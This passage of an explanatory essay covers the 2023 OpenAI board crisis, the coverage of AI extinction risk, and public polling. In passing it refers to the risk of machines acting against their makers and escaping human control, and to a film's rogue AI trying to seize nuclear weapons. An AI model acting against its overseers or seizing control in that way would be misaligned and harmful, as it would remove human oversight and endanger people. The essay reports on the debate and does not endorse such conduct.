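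The staff used that offer as a threat in a letter on Monday, saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Early reports counted more than 500 signatures. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* gives 738 by 5:10 p.m. New York time, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Meanwhile, investors were looking for ways to sue.

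The letter shows that almost everyone wanted Altman back, but people could sign it without wanting to build AI faster. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI, later told a jury that she signed because she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety (according to a report on Sarkari Forms). Employees who owned part of OpenAI also had a financial reason to keep it intact, since investors were about to value it at nearly $90 billion.

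The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday, which Axios reported the next day in *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023). Altman would return under a new board made up of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at first, and the new board agreed to an independent review. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

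### Doomers, boomers and "decels"

On Saturday, Fortune (2023) already linked a "leading early theory" about the dismissal to the schism between accelerationists and doomers. Marc Andreessen posted "E/acc!" that afternoon and shared posts that treated Altman's removal as a victory for doomers and "decels", the accelerationists' word for people who want to slow down. Lichtenberg (2023) collected the weekend's posts in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*. Beff Jezos, whom *Forbes* later identified as Guillaume Verdon, accused effective altruists of a plan to "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt."

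*The Economist* told the story most neatly, as a fight between "doomers" and "boomers". The Asia Business Daily's *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War* soon repeated this account for Korean readers. BGR placed the clash "at the heart of the drama", and Gizmodo wrote that the board had "undoubtedly" chosen Shear for his views on AI doom.

Some journalists were more careful. Vice's *‘I’m a Doomer’* reported Shear's opinions at length but said it was unclear whether ideology had influenced the directors. Crikey wrote that, with so little information about the dismissal, writers had "jemmied" it into the existing fight between optimists and doomers. The directors were largely to blame, because they had accused a famous man of dishonesty without giving an example, and their silence left others to guess at their reasons.

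The main figures were also hard to place in either camp. Lichtenberg named Musk as the leader of the doomers, although Musk had announced his own AI company that July. *The Economist* described doomers as early leaders with closed models and boomers as smaller firms trying to catch up. By that definition OpenAI was the leading doomer company, so the doomers there had dismissed the head of their own camp's leading company. The magazine acknowledged, however, that Altman seemed to sympathise with both groups.

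### What the theory had in its favour

Reporters had reasons to suspect a dispute over AI risk. Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism, and Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy. Sutskever led research on controlling superintelligence, and had reportedly commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI and burned it in front of the company's leaders. In October Toner had co-written an academic paper that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's. *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2023) quotes reporting in *The Atlantic* that ChatGPT's success had worsened "already present ideological rifts" inside the company.

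Shear had called himself a doomer, and in a podcast that summer he put the chance of an AI disaster at between 5% and 50%, according to Good Morning America. In September he had written that if AI was moving at a speed of 10, he would aim for 1 or 2.

These facts show what several people believed, but not why four directors voted as they did. Altman and Sutskever had signed the same statement on extinction. Sutskever and Toner were not close allies. He testified that they had seldom spoken in 2023, that he thought her paper "not far from obviously inappropriate", and that at one point he had supported removing her from the board. D'Angelo had no known ties to effective altruism.

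Shear fit the two-camp story worst of all. In the post where he called himself a doomer, he also said he was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI. When he took the job, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he would not have accepted without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. About 72 hours later, in a post quoted by Fortune (2023), he welcomed Altman's return as the path that "maximized safety" while treating everyone involved fairly. Altman thanked him for a "key and constructive role" in arranging it.

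### What came out later

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review its new board had ordered. The law firm WilmerHale had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It found that the old board's statement had accurately described its reasons, and that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development" or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

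OpenAI has published only its own summary of the review. Taylor and Summers, who supervised it, had joined the board under the agreement that reinstated Altman. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned digest of a *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026, says that WilmerHale briefed the two men orally and never wrote a report, although OODA Loop (2024) had said the lawyers submitted one. OpenAI had an interest in hearing that safety was not the issue, but none in confirming that the old board's accusation was its real reason for dismissing Altman, which makes the latter finding more credible.

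Toner gave her account in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. The journalist Keach Hagey added details from insiders in a 2025 book, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an extract from the book. Musk's lawsuit, which accuses Altman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose, then produced testimony from most of the people involved. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom for The Verge on evidence from Murati, Toner and Shivon Zilis, a former director close to Musk. The table lists the main specific allegations.

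| Allegation against Altman | Who makes it | Reply, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| He released ChatGPT without telling the board first | Toner, Zilis | Altman says it was a low-key release of a model that had been available for eight months |
| He did not disclose that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Toner, Hagey | OpenAI says he held it temporarily and had no financial interest in it |
| He said a safety committee had approved three changes to GPT-4 when it had approved one | Hagey | The committee's records are not public |
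| He did not report that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval | Hagey | The same |
| He told directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board | Unnamed sources in *The New York Times* | McCauley called this "absolutely false"; Altman disputes Toner's account of events |
| He told executives contradictory things and set them against one another | Murati, Sutskever | Altman says he is honest and did not try to deceive the board |

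**Candour** is the best-documented reason for the dismissal. It appears in the original statement, the law firm's findings and the testimony of Toner, McCauley and Sutskever. Toner told the court that the decision rested on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, not on any single event (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The individual examples are weaker than the pattern. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a LessWrong post, accepts that the board learned of ChatGPT from Twitter but doubts that this broke any rule, since nobody expected the chatbot to matter so much. That is a reasonable defence of one omission, but it does not address the allegation that Altman told the board something false about the safety committee.

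Altman answered in May 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Musk v. Altman live updates*. That could explain some of the cases, but it is less convincing when colleagues with different jobs and loyalties make the same complaint. Several of those colleagues, however, had discussed their experiences with each other before the vote.

Altman's management was also at issue. Sutskever had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He testified that most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He had also repeated a story, which Murati had heard from another executive, that the start-up incubator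 Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, he admitted that he had not asked that executive about it or spoken to several others named in the memo. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The memo was a poor investigation, and the directors should have checked it before acting. Murati has since supplied some of the first-hand evidence it lacked. She testified that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said the problems continued after his return. Yet she had wanted him back in November 2023, because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board had not followed a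 process people could trust. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience.

**Safety** has the least support of the three as a separate reason. Nobody has produced evidence that the directors dismissed Altman to stop a particular model or slow the company down. Reuters reported that week that a research advance called Q* might have played a part, but other sources soon disputed the report. Shear, Toner and the law firm had different interests, but none of them described a dispute over speed as the cause.

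The complaints about candour did involve safety, however. Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the board could not tell how well they worked. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a new version of GPT-4 needed a safety review, though he later admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through one. A director who thinks AI could kill people will take a false report about a safety check more seriously than one who regards AI as ordinary software. Belief in the danger may therefore have made the directors less willing to tolerate Altman's conduct, but they did not need that belief to dismiss a chief executive they no longer trusted.

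In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the claim that the board fired Altman over AI safety a false narrative, spread largely by Altman's allies and by people hostile to anyone who fears AI. He is broadly right that safety was not the cause, but journalists did not need Altman's allies to suggest it, because the directors had not made their reasons public and their backgrounds were known. The idea also remained useful to OpenAI, whose lawyer asked at Sutskever's deposition about Toner's links to Open Philanthropy and about the marriage between that organisation's co-founder and Anthropic's president.

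### Who gained and who lost

The story hurt effective altruists whether or not it was true. Two weeks before the dismissal, a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, of fraud. Now many people in Silicon Valley believed that the same movement had nearly destroyed the industry's most admired company. Jezos advised founders to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". This damage is hard to separate from that of the FTX collapse, and the harshest critics already despised effective altruism. But the safety camp did lose two sympathetic directors at the leading AI company when Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

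The crisis also damaged an idea the camp had relied on, that a non-profit board could restrain an AI company. The directors had full legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff could leave for Microsoft, and the company would then have been worth very little. David Sacks, later Trump's AI adviser, wanted the non-profit turned into an ordinary company, with a board of founders and investors who had "skin in the game". OpenAI partly did this in October 2025, when it made its commercial arm a public benefit corporation but left the non-profit in control.

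CJR concluded that those in favour of acceleration "appear to have won the day", and quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who thought an attempt to slow AI down would instead speed it up. CJR and Evans were right that OpenAI would keep selling products as fast as before, but the winner was Altman, who had called for AI licensing before the Senate six months earlier and was never a reliable member of the accelerationist camp. The accelerationists mainly gained an example they could use to warn against giving safety advocates a vote at any company.

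Over the following year, OpenAI's safety staff lost influence. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported Leike's complaint about "shiny products" alongside Toner's account of Altman. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left that spring, refused to sign exit terms that would have barred him from criticising the company. Campbell testified that OpenAI eliminated both of its teams working on long-term safety, and that about half of her team left rather than take other jobs there.

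The people who left gave different reasons, which makes it hard to call these departures the doomers' final defeat. Leike complained about the company's priorities. Sutskever, who founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, testified that he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company. Campbell told the jury that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, which xAI's owner, Musk, was suing for abandoning its mission.

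## How much coverage there was, and what the public thought

Researchers who counted articles found that journalists wrote far more about AI after ChatGPT appeared, and in a more worried tone, but that only a small part of the coverage concerned extinction. Critics of the extinction warnings had often complained that the press spent 2023 writing about the end of the world. In polls, about half of Americans said they were worried that AI might end humanity when asked about it, but few raised the concern themselves.

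### More articles, and more worried ones

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage in the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold, although their abstract gives the increase as tenfold.

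Researchers used software to label 49,120 sentences about AI with "semantic frames", or standard types of situation. For example, a sentence in which artists warn against AI-generated images contains the frame *Warning*, with the artists as the speaker. The labels record what a sentence describes, which a count of positive and negative words cannot do.

The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger, crime or deception rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of that increase may just be because later articles mentioned AI more often, giving each more chances to contain such a frame. But danger frames also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%, and the *Warning* frame became three times as common.

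Two of the researchers then read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from after. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud. The share about broad or unexplained "AI risks" also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

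British headlines about AI also became more frequent. For *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) gathered 671 headlines from January to May 2023, with 38 from January and 195 from May. They sorted the headlines by hand into six themes, the largest of which was "Impending Danger", with 37%. Only 13% described something useful that AI could do. Roe and Perkins called the coverage sensationalised and found little difference between left-wing and right-wing newspapers.

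The 37% includes headlines about dangers other than extinction. Roe and Perkins put both Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation" and "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" in the danger category. They did not count headlines about extinction separately.

Both studies stop at the end of May 2023, so they cover the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, but almost none of the reaction to the one-sentence statement on extinction, which appeared on 30 May.

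In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Only a few raised a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses. The most common complaint, in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Vicsek and colleagues also counted the three newspapers' articles on AI from 2010 to 2024. The number peaked in 2019, fell, and then surged in 2023.

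They found that an article's tone depended heavily on its sources. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. But in 2023 several people with very large stakes, such as Sam Altman, were warning of catastrophe, so a frightening article was no longer a sign that the journalist had looked beyond the industry.

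### The share that was about extinction

The best estimate comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the articles that reported at least one harm or risk, of which there were 16,312, and to summarise each harm and assign it to a category. An article could count in several categories.

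The first column of figures below comes from their study. The second is a recalculation that uses all 42,853 articles as the base.

| Category | Share of articles reporting a harm | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and bias | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% | 5.4% |
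| Content safety, such as abusive or violent material | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Among articles that reported some harm, existential risk appeared in 6.7% of those from North America and 9.0% of those from Europe. The share was higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%). Worldwide, discrimination and bias appeared in 13.0% of these articles and privacy in 13.6%. The AI ethics camp's subjects therefore got more coverage than extinction. The camp could still fairly say that a deepfake victim or a wrongly arrested man got less attention than Hinton.

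These figures are approximate. When Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on 1,060 harms, it scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they judged about 15% of its labels plainly wrong. They reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases. They could not retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls. Their existential category was broad and included wars caused by a loss of control over AI. But the period they studied begins eleven months before ChatGPT's release and ends a year and a half after the extinction statement, so the share in May and June 2023 was probably well above the average.

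The choice of categories can change the result. In a second study of the same period, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted 12,385 articles from six countries using a list of risks compiled at MIT. They placed 20% of the American articles in the category "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". That category includes both machines that escape human control and chatbots that make mistakes, so the figure doesn't show how much of the coverage was about the safety camp's concerns. Left-leaning American outlets wrote more about the mistakes, and right-leaning ones more about the danger to humankind.

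### Why it seemed like more

A subject can keep a small share of the news and still become much more visible. If *N* is the number of articles about AI and *s* the share that mention extinction, the number of extinction articles changes between two periods by a factor of

(*N*₂ / *N*₁) × (*s*₂ / *s*₁).

Ryazanov and colleagues found that *N* grew by a factor of 6.4. Even if the share of extinction stories had stayed the same, readers would have seen more than six times as many of them, and if the share had doubled, nearly thirteen times as many. Someone who had hardly ever seen such a story would notice the change, but would be less likely to notice the hundreds of additional articles about new products.

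Researchers who count articles also give each one the same weight, even though some get more attention from readers. The essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ian Hogarth, for example, had unusually many readers. The extinction stories featured famous scientists and came in bursts around an open letter or a summit, when several newspapers ran them on the same day.

Vague language probably contributed too. An article that mentions "the dangers of AI" without explaining them may be about fraud, but a reader who has just heard Hinton on the radio can easily assume it is about extinction.

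### What people told pollsters

In the first half of 2023, several organisations asked Americans about extinction from AI. They included Monmouth University, the polling companies YouGov and Ipsos (the latter for Reuters), and Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism.

| Pollster | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth | January | Worry that AI could eventually threaten the human race's existence | 55% very or somewhat worried |
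| YouGov | April | Concern about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos | May | Whether AI poses risks to humanity | 61% yes, 22% no |
| Rethink Priorities | April | Likelihood of extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities | April | The same within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
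| Rethink Priorities | April | The most likely cause of human extinction, from a list | 4% chose AI, 42% nuclear war |

The results range from 4% to 61%, but they do not contradict one another. People can worry about something unlikely, such as a plane crash. The Reuters/Ipsos question was the easiest to agree with, because "risks to humanity" could mean unemployment or disinformation. Reuters nevertheless reported the answer under the headline that AI "threatens humanity's future". When people must choose the single most likely cause, few might choose AI even if everyone took it seriously, as long as they feared nuclear war more.

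In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns for more attention to the subject, asked 350 Americans to name three things that might cause human extinction within a century. Only 12.3% mentioned AI unprompted, up from 6.9% in a similar survey in December 2022. The group described this as growth of 178%, but the growth was 78%, because the later figure is 178% of the earlier one. The group suggested that coverage of ChatGPT might explain the increase.

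Public support for a pause was much broader than belief in imminent extinction. Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour and 25% against, and YouGov found between 58% and 61% in favour, depending on how it described the proposal. Like the signatories Struckman and Kupiec had interviewed, many people outside the industry apparently wanted AI companies to slow down for reasons more ordinary than imminent extinction.

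General unease about AI rose quickly during 2023 and then levelled off. The Pew Research Center found in December 2022 that 38% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By August 2023 the figure was 52%, and in June 2025 it was 50%. When YouGov repeated its question about the end of the human race in the summer of 2025, 43% were concerned, slightly fewer than in April 2023, despite two years of warnings from eminent scientists and much better AI.

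The subject also remained a low priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. However, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on personal relationships, and only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity. A 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71% of Americans feared AI would permanently put too many people out of work.

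Few voters treated AI as a priority, which helps explain why politicians felt little pressure to act. Most Americans polled in October 2025 said superintelligence should be banned, but they may still choose a candidate because of rents or immigration. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, despite the open letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

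### Tests of articles and slogans

The Existential Risk Observatory also tested whether a single article or video could change people's minds. It showed seven items about extinction from AI to 50 Americans each and asked them the same questions before and after.

| Item | More aware of AI as a cause of extinction | Rise in mean probability of human extinction | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
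| *The Economist* | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *TIME*, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

The seventh item, another *TIME* essay, raised the probability by about 4 points and concern by 1.3. One of its two writers was Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory.

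Yudkowsky's essay produced the largest rise in the probability people gave, which counts against the view that it was too extreme to persuade anyone. The Observatory concluded that items from trusted sources work better, since more than 80% of participants expressed some trust in the four most successful outlets and about 58% in Fox News. With only 50 people per item, however, a result of 48% has a margin of error of

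1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 50) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points in either direction. The differences among the top four mean nothing, and the gap between them and Fox News could be due to the content of the items instead of trust. The Observatory had no control group, and participants could easily guess what answer it hoped for. It also questioned them straight after they had read or watched the item, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

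Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four messages. This method forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important.

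Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond more to dangers they can connect with their own lives. They acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did move public opinion, but they argue that many viewers then remembered bombed cities, while nobody remembers an AI takeover.

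The four researchers work for two organisations concerned with the risks of AI, the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, and for a campaign agency, Blue State. They believe in the danger of extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to lose. But the test only ranks messages against each other, so a message in last place may still have had an effect. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy message could lower its average, as happened to the mental health theme, where a message about a chatbot therapist did very badly.

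The two sets of results are compatible, since the Observatory measured belief and Trippenbach and colleagues measured motivation. An article can convince someone that extinction is possible without motivating them to call a senator. The results don't settle whether campaigners should talk about jobs and children, because people who join a campaign out of fear for their jobs may be satisfied by a law that protects jobs and does nothing about superintelligence. MIRI chose its blunter strategy partly to avoid this problem.

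### Covers, films and a catchphrase

Magazines brought the argument to people who would never have read LessWrong. *The Economist* had "How to worry wisely about AI" on its cover in April 2023. In June, *TIME* printed "The End of Humanity", with the letters A and I highlighted in the last word, and asked how real the risk was.

Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, about the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb, opened that July. In interviews, Nolan said that leading AI researchers had told him they were facing their own "Oppenheimer moment". Altman wrote on Twitter that he had hoped the film would inspire children to become physicists, but that it had missed the mark.

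João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage of AI in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that all three newspapers often likened AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. The newspapers also treated AI's arrival as unavoidable and only its direction as open. Magalhães thinks this served the technology companies, because it left little room for people who did not want the technology at all.

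The nuclear comparison is useful in one respect, since physicists in the 1940s also built something they feared because they expected others to build it first. But it is misleading about the danger, because the extinction argument is about machines that act against their makers' wishes, while a bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it. The physicists also worked in secret for a government at war, whereas AI companies sell their products to the public.

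By the end of 2023, p(doom) had become a topic of casual conversation in San Francisco, and Kevin Roose explained the term to readers of *The New York Times* that December. *The Washington Post* wrote about Stanford students who had taken up the cause of preventing an AI catastrophe, and in March 2024 *The New Yorker* published Andrew Marantz's profile of the Bay Area's "A.I. doomsayers", whose dinner guests compared their p(doom) estimates. Such articles made these communities more familiar to readers, but they could also make the fear seem peculiar to the Bay Area, although Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared it by then.

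The rogue AI from the 2023 *Mission: Impossible* film returned in a May 2025 sequel, in which it tried to seize the world's nuclear weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that such films help people imagine losing control of AI, but also lead them to put it in the same category as supervillains. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary first shown at the Sundance festival in January 2026, covered the real debate about AI.

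Campaigners have moved to YouTube. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that safety groups were approaching science educators and other online creators, including the hosts of Veritasium, a channel with more than 20 million subscribers. ControlAI, a British non-profit, had received just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. These figures don't measure whether the videos persuaded anyone. The title of one such video, "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", suggests that some in the movement still use fear of death to promote their cause.

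### Two camps or several

Some reporters saw more than two sides from the start. Two days after the pause letter became public, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) described several groups with different and sometimes competing aims. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a guide written soon afterwards, warned that the groups were fluid and that insiders disagreed even on basic definitions. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* distinguished people concerned with the far future, people alarmed by today's chatbots and deepfakes, and people who thought mainly of profit or national security. Bristow and colleagues objected that even the split between ethics and safety was a caricature.

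The simpler story of doomers against accelerationists took over in the autumn of 2023, with Marc Andreessen's manifesto and the crisis at OpenAI. The "doomer" label was still in use in September 2025, when Kaste (2025) introduced Nate Soares to American radio listeners as one of the "AI Doomers".

A year later, after several researchers at the leading AI companies had spoken publicly about extinction, news organisations published new guides to the debate. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasted Dario Amodei of Anthropic with Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, who called talk of extinction nonsense. An AFP guide from the same day, which eNCA published as *Doomers and boosters* (2026), added a cautious middle group of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It said most doomers now came from inside the AI companies, universities, or both.

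AFP's version is an improvement, but several people fit it badly. AFP presents Amodei as the leading doomer inside the industry, though his company builds some of the most powerful models in the world, and it acknowledges that critics call this hypocritical. It puts Yann LeCun in the "go-faster camp" because he dismisses the danger, but doubting that AI will kill everyone is different from wanting to abolish regulation. AFP also repeats the claim that Altman's dismissal was a coup by "safety-focused colleagues", which most of the later testimony does not support. Its guide has no category for the AI ethics camp.

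*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, gave a better account, describing the debate as "not a clash between two opposing sides" but one among many competing voices and ideologies. The pictures with the article show Amodei, Hinton, Timnit Gebru, David Sacks, Steve Bannon and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Sacks and Bannon both worked for Donald Trump but disagree about restricting AI. Gebru and Hinton both want the companies restrained, but Gebru thinks Hinton's main reason is a fantasy.
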